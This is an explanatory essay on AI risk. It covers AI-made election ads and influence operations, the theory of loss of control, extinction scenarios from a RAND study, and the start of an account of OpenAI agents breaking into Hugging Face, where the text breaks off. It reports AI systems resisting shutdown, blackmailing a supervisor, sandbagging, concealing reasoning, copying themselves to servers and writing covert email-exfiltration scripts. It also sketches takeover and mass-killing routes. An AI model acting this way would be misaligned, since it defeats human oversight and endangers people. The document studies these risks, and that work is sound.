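The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large American test of AI-generated advertising. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns and outside groups spent over $187 million on nearly 300 AI-made ads, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to Connecticut Public's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic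 candidate for the Senate, won despite a fake video that showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

The ads may still have had an effect, because the Republicans might have lost by more without them. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study that could settle this. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) explains that the $187 million also includes ads in which AI only touched up the pictures. Ads also can't answer a viewer's objections the way a chatbot can. In the 2025 experiment, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

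Fake accounts were common, but few people saw what they posted. The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six U.S. election races and judged that roughly one in nine came from inauthentic accounts, some of which were run by real people. Yet posts by real users received 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). Cyabra had no evidence that the fake accounts changed any votes.

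### How strong persuasion can have a weak effect

The experiments and the campaigns don't contradict each other, because the experiments paid for the attention that the campaigns failed to get. The average effect on a population is roughly

share of people who have the conversation × average shift among those people.

Suppose a campaign persuades 1% of voters to have a conversation like the ones in the experiments. (The 1% is invented.) If they respond as the participants did, average opinion moves by

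0.01 × 13 = 0.13 points,

and ten months later by about 0.02 points. A better AI model might raise the 13 to 15, but reaching ten times as many people would multiply the whole effect by ten. For mass propaganda, reach therefore matters more than further gains in persuasive skill.

The assessment is different for small audiences, because someone who wants to influence a few officials or cheat one lonely person out of their savings doesn't need to reach millions of people.

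One of Anthropic's cases comes close to this. An operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise an AI was involved. They already knew the activist, so the operators didn't have to earn their attention or trust. Nobody measured whether the contacts changed their minds. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two, but that scale measures spread, which is a poor guide to the danger of a campaign like this.

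### An easy harm to name and a hard one to measure

Propaganda, like other kinds of misuse, has a culprit and a motive, so it is easy to describe, but the damage it does is much harder to measure. A company that has been hacked can list the files the hackers copied. Propaganda may change many people's views very slightly, but the news, their families and the price of food also influence them, and few could say which influence made the difference. An ordinary opinion poll can't detect a shift of 0.13 points, let alone trace it to one campaign, although a shift that small could still decide a very close election.

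The people who run these campaigns aren't reliable witnesses either. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events in Latin America that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Popularity is also easy to fake. A Turkish company used Claude to build a system for manipulating Malaysian elections. Clients could choose how many fake views a politician should receive.

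Some of the harm may never show up in votes. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that he worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Once people know that any video could be fake, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. To measure such effects, researchers would have to track what the same people see and believe for years, and they depend on social media companies for much of the data.

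## How could an AI system cause great harm that nobody asked for?

Hackers, weapon-makers and propagandists who use AI choose the harm it helps them do. People who fear loss of control have to explain how a catastrophe could happen when nobody chose it. The best-known illustration is Bostrom's imagined AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It has no hostility toward people, but it takes metal and energy to make more paperclips, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off. Bostrom picked a silly goal to show that an AI could cause a disaster without having a sinister goal, not to forecast what would happen.

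The general argument has five steps:

1. An AI system has a goal that differs from what people want.
2. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help with that goal, as they would with most goals.
3. The system can plan and act over long periods.
4. It hides what it is doing, or resists when people try to correct it.
5. It gains so much power that people can't undo the result.

The conclusion needs all five, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

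### A goal that nobody intended

Nobody can write down everything people value, so developers reward AI systems for something simpler that they can measure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to test drugs.

The real examples are much smaller. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

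Newer systems also do things nobody intended. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to protect models against malicious instructions hidden in what they read. That September, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, a scientific panel of 40 experts found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

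There is good evidence that AI systems pick up unintended goals, but much less evidence that those goals could be terrible. Thorstad points out that a system which valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would hardly matter. To cause a catastrophe, a system has to care so little about people losing power, or so much about something else, that it accepts that loss. When Thorstad put Russell's example to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused to give anyone tumours.

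Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an AI might learn human values from enough human examples just as well as it learns faces from photographs. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but an AI that has learned from photographs almost never leaves it out.

GPT-4o's refusal shows that it can recognise the right answer, but not what an agent will do when breaking a rule would earn a higher score. Grace also says her comparison would fail if a system understood its situation and pretended to have the goals its trainers wanted, because its real goals could then be almost anything.

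### Why power helps with most goals

A system that books flights can't book any while it is switched off, and a system that does medical research could do more research with more computers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would therefore pursue some of the same things. Bostrom developed this idea, now known as instrumental convergence, in 2012. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the commonly proposed examples: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

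Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In a much simplified version, a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of these *n* + 1 outcomes, the probability that it does better by staying on is

*n* / (*n* + 1).

The more options shutdown would remove, the larger the share of possible goals that are better served by avoiding it. That share is 90% with 9 other outcomes and 99% with 99.

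But developers don't pick goals at random. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that the mathematical result is an average over all theoretically possible goals, most of which nobody would train a system to have.

Thorstad raises a different objection, that an agent might not pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an AI that did pursue power would have to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity to cause a catastrophe. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would set back many goals. For example, an AI that wants a supermarket to make money needs living customers.

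The bank example is persuasive because we assume that Thorstad has decent values. An AI system might not have them, which is the earlier worry about unintended goals. The usefulness of power isn't very worrying if training reliably gives AI systems a strong concern for people, but otherwise Thorstad's objection gives no reason to expect them to hold back from seeking it.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position in between. He thinks the claim about power contains some truth but may not predict much, because you can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Owning a newspaper is more useful than owning a laboratory if you want to win an election, but not if you want to cure a disease. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute power, because that would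 help with almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, we can learn little about strong systems from weak ones that show no interest in power.

There is little direct evidence of power-seeking. *Institutional AI* cites a systematic review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in existing systems and suggested that they weren't yet sophisticated enough for it. That may be the reason, but clear examples would also be missing if the theory were wrong.

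The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer, because they also took over the computers running their own evaluation. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course. But according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain both that attitude to humans and that ambition, so the incident supports the theory less than it first seems to.

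### Working towards a goal for months

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents couldn't operate on their own long enough for loss of control to occur. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

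A job that takes a person a working month, or 160 hours, is 320 times as long as one that takes half an hour. The number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂ 320 ≈ 8.3.

That would take about 58 months at seven months each, or about 39 at the 4.7 months AISI estimated for cyber tasks. Either trend could slow or speed up. A task that takes a programmer a month is also still much easier than a takeover, because nobody is trying to stop the programmer.

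Agents have improved a lot since February. GPT-6.2 Astra stayed on task during the many hours it spent breaking through AISI's Zero Energy network, though it had a single clear objective and faced no human defenders.

An AI system that can work for a long time need not care about the distant future. In Grace's example, a player who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that game gathering resources to invest in playing better chess. She also doubts that businesses want systems that will pursue a goal by any available means, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways.

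In 2022 Grace could imagine an economy that mostly used systems like image generators, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Developers have since made agents a major focus, so that possibility looks less likely. Her point about short-term goals remains more plausible, but a company that asks an agent to manage its investments for ten years has given it a long-term goal, and the agent has to keep running to reach it.

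### Hiding and resisting correction

If a correction would stop an AI system from reaching its goal, the system has a reason to avoid being corrected. Its safest way to do that is to behave well while people are watching and can still intervene.

Researchers have seen parts of this in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models now also regularly recognise when they are being tested. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports, citing Axios's sources, that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or of giving misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. This claim is second-hand, and outsiders can't check it.

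Thorstad discusses an experiment on resistance to shutdown in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In another experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered more problems in 88–95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to accept shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they said that this instruction took priority over all others.

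Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence about catastrophes. It was one study of one harmless task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models and told them how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would erase them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted harder after being told this, so the original result looks more like confusion over conflicting instructions.

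The reassuring results have a weakness too, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The complaint of Barnett and colleagues, that good behaviour never counts against the theory, applies here too. Some researchers hope to settle the matter by also examining what happens inside models, but they can't yet do this reliably.

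### Power that people can't take back

A hostile system can do only limited damage if people can disconnect it. Bengio and colleagues describe three features of a system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do: the importance of what it works with, such as a power grid; what it can reach, such as the internet; and what it has permission to do, such as move money.

A system would be much harder to disconnect if it could copy itself to other computers. The models that Bengio and colleagues reviewed couldn't reliably complete key steps, such as passing cloud-computing companies' identity checks. In at least one laboratory study, though, researchers presented code to a model as its own, and the model copied it to new servers. Bengio and colleagues saw these as only early signs, because a system would have to use several such capabilities together for a long time in the real world,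 and no existing system could.

The UN panel's later brief doesn't predict severe loss of control either, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Christiano is far more alarmed. He thinks a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. His warning depends on AI soon speeding up its own development, which he expects to produce billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything.

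To stop a harmful AI system, people would need to notice the danger in time and be willing to act on it. A government that ran its hospitals, tax offices and payments on AI couldn't switch the systems off without hurting its own citizens, so it might leave them running even if they did nothing to prevent a shutdown.

### Working against the overseers

All five steps happen in the active route to loss of control. The most detailed example is *AI 2027*, which Larsen published with Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in April 2025.

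The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 cares about succeeding at its tasks and treats most other things as annoying constraints. When OpenBrain has it design a successor, Agent-4 plans to make the new model loyal to Agent-4. Researchers find evidence of this, but the company is racing a Chinese rival, and a committee decides to keep using Agent-4. The successor wins the trust of the US government, gains control of factories and robots, and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

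Kokotajlo and colleagues published research supplements with the story, but these support some parts of it much better than others.

| What happens | How they support it |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research during 2027 | They argue for it by extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do and estimating how much this would speed up research |
| China steals one of OpenBrain's models | They argue for it by comparing the company's security with what state hackers can do |
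| Agent-4 acquires unintended goals | They argue that training could cause this, but choose its particular goals from several possibilities |
| The committee keeps using Agent-4 despite the warning | They stipulate it, and in another ending the committee slows down |
| The successor wins people's trust and gains control of industry | They describe how it might happen, but mostly stipulate that it succeeds |
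| The successor kills nearly everyone | They stipulate it |

The supplements mostly cover how capable AI could become and how fast. The part of the story where the AI has to defeat people relies much more on the writers' choices. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the scenario is less well grounded after the end of 2026, and the takeover happens in that later period.

The other ending begins with the same technology and the same hidden disloyalty, but the committee slows down, researchers build systems they can understand better, and a small group of people stays in control. So even in this scenario, takeover depends on what people do after the warning. If the 2027 dates are wrong, that would count against the extrapolation, but it wouldn't show that a system like Agent-4 is impossible.

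### Handing over decisions

People could lose control even if no AI system were disloyal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and they can spend because most of them do useful work. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century. A coffee company needs customers who can pay and workers who will turn up, so it has to offer both groups something, even if its owners care only about profit.

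Suppose AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, so managers hand over more decisions. Workers lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, and those companies can spend their profits on lobbying against limits on AI. People who try to protect their position in one area find they have already lost influence in the others.

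In the milder version, people stay rich, perhaps by owning shares in AI companies or receiving payments from the state, but they have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities. Each system could be doing exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems won't be enough. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

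Earlier machines mostly made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may eventually do the new jobs as well. The evidence so far is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report studies from the United States and Denmark that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment, but several other studies found fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022. Neither result shows people losing political influence, which comes much later in the argument.

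People might also keep their political power even if they lost their economic importance. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and it still answers to voters. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and its citizens still run its courts, army and civil service. Under gradual disempowerment, AI would do much of that work too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Unrest caused by mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by disrupting the factories, power stations and international trade needed to make advanced chips. Voters might also demand limits on AI while they still had the power to get them. Gradual disempowerment is most plausible if people stay comfortable enough not to object until it is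 too late.

### Losing control to nobody

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control even if no machine gains it. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook isn't fully in control, because he will still go hungry. AI can take away this kind of control just by causing more trouble than people can handle.

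Their examples include courts flooded with fake evidence made with AI and research journals flooded with fake papers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a court's staff can check 100 pieces of evidence a day, and AI raises the number that arrive from 90 to 120. The court used to keep up, but now the backlog grows by 20 a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. Judges must either let cases wait or stop checking properly. The people who submit fake evidence want to win their own cases, and none of them is trying to overwhelm the court.

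A catastrophe would take many failures like the slow court at once, in systems that depend on each other. Chin describes how smaller disruptions could gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a critical event that it would once have survived. A bank panic, for example, is more dangerous if people can't tell real announcements from fake ones and the courts can't settle disputes. But such a collapse also depends on institutions failing to adapt. The court could hire more staff, use AI to check evidence or punish people who submit fakes.

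Chin and colleagues' definition is also very broad. They count an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy as an example of AI goals diverging from human ones, and they say that loss-of-control scenarios in their sense have long existed. Bengio and colleagues would not call a court flooded with fakes loss of control, because the AI systems that produced the fakes may all be doing what their users want. The broader definition helps people notice that they can be unable to run their own institutions even while every AI system remains under somebody's control.

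### Why the slower routes are harder to describe

*AI 2027* has characters, a secret plot and a committee meeting where someone could still have stopped it. This makes the story easy to follow, but it also makes it sound like a film, so listeners may not believe that any of it will happen.

The slower routes have the opposite problem. It is easy to believe that a company will replace its accountants with AI or that a court will fall behind. But Chin finds that gradual loss of control has no single defining event, so a storyteller has nothing to build up to. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to look healthy by the usual measures while people lose influence over it. A description of that process in 2035 might sound like ordinary economic growth.

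In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. Researchers can't say how capable a system would have to be before it became dangerous, because few have worked out in detail what it would need to do. For the active route, they could build a threat model by following one system from training to escape and identifying who could stop it at each point. For the other routes, they would need something more like a set of economic and political statistics. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how much influence people have already lost. Labour's share of national income would be an obvious place to start, although it could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

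## By what physical means could AI kill everyone?

An AI system that nobody could switch off would still need a physical way to kill people. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many, because people live in very different places and some would see the danger coming and hide. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these places and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

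The most direct study of whether AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND. Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three threats that people often call existential.

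This design avoids the argument about what AI systems will want, which nobody can currently settle. A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but finding all three unconvincing wouldn't confirm it, because an AI might use a fourth method.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The CNN story that Scripps News carried says people generally understand these weapons to be capable of ending all human life. Vermeer's team disagrees. To kill all 8.3 billion people directly, each warhead would have to kill

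8,300,000,000 / 12,000 ≈ 690,000 people,

and most people don't live that close together. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland either. Burning cities and forests would darken the sky, but even if an AI aimed at the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Recent estimates of the deaths from a full-scale nuclear war, including the famine afterwards, exceed five billion. That would be the worst event in human history, and it could still leave about three billion people alive.

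An AI would also have to get the weapons launched. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team considered three ways this could happen. A government could give AI a role in its nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times reports that the team thought strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that a government could weaken them by bringing AI into the decision.

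Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told CNN that nuclear facilities are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet. She gave the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, which had to get in on a USB drive. Stuxnet shows that malware can cross an air gap, though an AI would need a person to carry the drive or some other way to reach the equipment. An air gap also wouldn't stop an AI from deceiving a president.

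Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who helps oversee the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CNN that very few AI people know or even worry about nuclear weapons. He agrees that AI increases some of the risks, but says the weapons themselves are still the real danger. On that view, it makes sense to worry that a false warning could start a war next year, whether or not a superintelligence ever exists.

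### Pathogens

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave

8,300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 830,000 survivors.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave only 5,000 survivors. Both figures are for a disease that everyone catches, so the real number of survivors would probably be higher.

The team nevertheless took this case more seriously than nuclear war. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about the outbreak. An AI would have to find these people and infect them or kill them another way.

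The report's team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. Extinction this way would depend on someone doing laboratory work that people still find difficult, and on the AI surviving its own attack. If a pandemic killed enough power-station and data-centre workers, the computers running the AI would almost certainly shut down before the AI could reach the last villages.

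### Greenhouse gases

Vermeer argues that ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles if they had to. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. His team estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The world makes more plastic than that every year.

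The comparison with plastic makes the amount sound easy to produce, but plastic factories don't have to hide. Suppose an AI needed 300 megatons and had ten years to make them. It would have to produce

300,000,000 / (10 × 365) ≈ 82,000 tonnes a day

without inspectors, suppliers or its own workers working out what the gas was for. If it released the gas as it went along, scientists who monitor the atmosphere could notice. If it stored the gas first, it would have to hide an enormous stockpile.

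The report says that this case "does present a true extinction threat" and might refute the hypothesis, but that it's unclear how AI would help bring it about. Of the methods considered, this one looks the most capable of killing everyone, and AI's contribution to it is the hardest to see. The claim that no habitable place would remain is also less certain than the tonnage, because it concerns a climate far hotter than any people have experienced.

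### What a human ally could supply

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. A person who wanted to help could supply some of them.

| What the AI would need | What a human ally could supply |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | The objective itself, in which case the attack would be misuse |
| Control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants | Hands, money and access, but only to places the ally can get into |
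| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Willing help and a respectable front, although each extra person in a plot might expose it |
| The ability to carry on without people | Help for a while, but the ally would eventually have to die too |

Recruiting helpers may not be hard for an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They also mention that many users demanded the return of GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew it, and that a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. What these users and parade-goers did was easy and harmless. Few of them would have spent years filling tanks with a gas that would kill their families, though an AI could try to lie to them about what was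 in the tanks.

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, from Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, notes that the most dangerous physical actions need the cooperation of several people. That protects humanity against a lone fanatic with an AI system as well as against the AI itself. Even a group of fanatics would struggle to kill the last isolated survivors, because someone would have to reach them after most of the group was dead.

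### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival, thinks RAND examined the wrong step. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone they want to rule. German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and then the whole of the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. That is

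1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

of the population. The same share of the world's population today would be about 1.1 million people.

The Observatory says that once an AI was in control, it could kill people by any method and take as long as it liked. It could order some people to kill others, as many governments have done during genocides. It could also ask a few people to build a weapon and give them a false reason for building it.

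The Dutch example proves less than it seems to. The German army had already invaded the country and was winning, so the bombing wasn't the only reason for the surrender. The Dutch also expected most of their people to survive surrender, whereas people who knew that an AI intended to kill them all would gain nothing by surrendering. In one respect, the AI case is worse. The German occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting, but an AI that controlled the whole world would face no foreign army.

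A reader of the Observatory's article objected that it changes the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone. The objection is fair to RAND, but the obstacles RAND found would be much smaller for an AI that already ruled. Such an AI would control the inspectors, so it wouldn't have to hide a gas factory from them. It would still need machines that could run without people, though it would have plenty of time to build them. The Observatory's argument therefore depends mainly on whether an AI could take control.

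Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI might be able to kill everyone, even without being smarter than people. It asks readers to imagine another planet whose highly skilled, fast-growing population is as large as ours and is trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would be worried. But this is a better argument for the collapse of civilisation than for extinction, since the people on that planet would have no way to reach a village that has no electricity.

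### An AI that builds its own means

Soares expects a superintelligence to make its own weapons. He told CNN that it might create its own life forms in an automated laboratory. He also worries about Elon Musk's plan for robots that could build power stations and factories, which would then make more robots. Soares calls this "a new mechanical life form".

This is also where he disagrees most with RAND. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, so an AI would need extinction as its objective. The indifferent AI that Soares fears would need only a use for more computers. It might cover farmland with factories, or produce so much heat that people couldn't survive. RAND's claim is reasonable for the three methods it studied, but they don't include industry expanding until there is no room for people. An AI could run such an industry only if machines could do nearly all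 the physical work.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how that might happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Then robots replace the workers, and factories run by themselves. Finally, nanotechnology, or microscopic machinery, takes over production. The paper estimates that the first stage could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. But a self-sustaining machine economy needs far more than robots. *The AI industrial explosion* lists chip factories, refined silicon, machine tools, energy, roads and bridges among the things such an economy would have to make and maintain.

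In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to return to the factory every week for joint repairs needs many people to maintain it.

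Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then, since it would be profitable, or that AI systems will be good enough to relearn it by trial and error. Even so, she guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running.

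An AI that killed those people would destroy itself too, so Cotra argues that it would have to become self-sufficient first. That assumes the AI cares whether it survives, or needs to survive to reach its goal. RAND sets a weaker requirement, that the AI last long enough to kill the remaining survivors. This might take a few years and wouldn't require the AI to make any new chips.

Cotra also points out that an AI might take over while it still needed people for important physical tasks. If the number it needed fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it might be enough.

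### The robots of 2026

Today's robots are nowhere near this. Musk promised 10,000 of Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots in 2025, but in January 2026 he spoke of "several hundred" (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*). In October Tesla announced that it had started production on a line in California. Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production*, 2026). But Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla is still having trouble with the robots' hands, durability and AI, as are rivals such as Boston Dynamics.

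Even 20,000 robots a week is only about a million a year. At that rate, making 100 million would take almost a century, but it would take less than seven years if production doubled every year. Cotra thinks a steady trend like that would be worth extrapolating once it started. Lee would first want to know how long each robot lasts, because a factory that mostly replaces broken robots adds few to the total.

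Soares's scenario can't happen with today's machines, and nobody can say with much confidence when it could. Even a superintelligence would need time to build and test things, and to replace parts that fail, such as motors.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

People who argue about whether AI could "end humanity" often have different outcomes in mind. Soares told CNN that he means "the last human drawing the last breath". Others use "doom" to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, for example, is for a catastrophic outcome, which needn't kill everyone. A person could accept his figure and also agree with RAND that extinction would be extremely difficult to achieve.

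*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes. In extinction, every human is dead. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the ability to restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may even be rich, but they can never regain meaningful influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause one of these outcomes doesn't show that it could cause another.

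The choice of outcome changes the verdict on each method:

| What happens | Could it be a global catastrophe? | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone launches every nuclear warhead | Yes, with billions of deaths | Probably not, according to RAND |
| Engineered pathogens spread around the world | Yes, even if most people survived | RAND couldn't rule it out |
| Someone releases very potent greenhouse gases | Yes, probably in smaller amounts | Yes, according to RAND, with enough gas, but the role of AI is unclear |
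| AI takes control of the world | Yes, even without mass killing | Only if the AI later kills people or makes the planet uninhabitable |

Governments can use a broader standard than human extinction. An earlier RAND report for the US government (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) also covers events that seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide without killing everyone. By that standard, the nuclear case goes from the least worrying of RAND's three cases to one of the most urgent, because the weapons already exist.

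Vermeer argues that because extinction would be difficult to cause, people shouldn't halt AI development and give up its benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". But his study measured how hard it would be to kill the last survivors, and someone could want to halt AI because of the five billion deaths that might come before that. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly complains that RAND treats two of the three nuclear routes as serious risks and sets them aside only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

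A catastrophe that leaves many survivors may still lead to extinction. If a disease left 830,000 people alive at random, a town of 10,000 would have about one survivor. Many of these people might never find each other, and they would have to grow food without fuel, fertiliser or spare parts. Vermeer's team accepts that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, which could be an ordinary drought.

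## Have AI agents already done harm on their own?

The harm AI agents have done so far is tiny compared with these catastrophes. But in 2026, agents got into the computers of real companies and governments without being told to, and people had to repair the damage. The best-documented case began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

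### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI resumed a set of tests called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can attack software. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to get a secret code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to see what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

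Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with each other.

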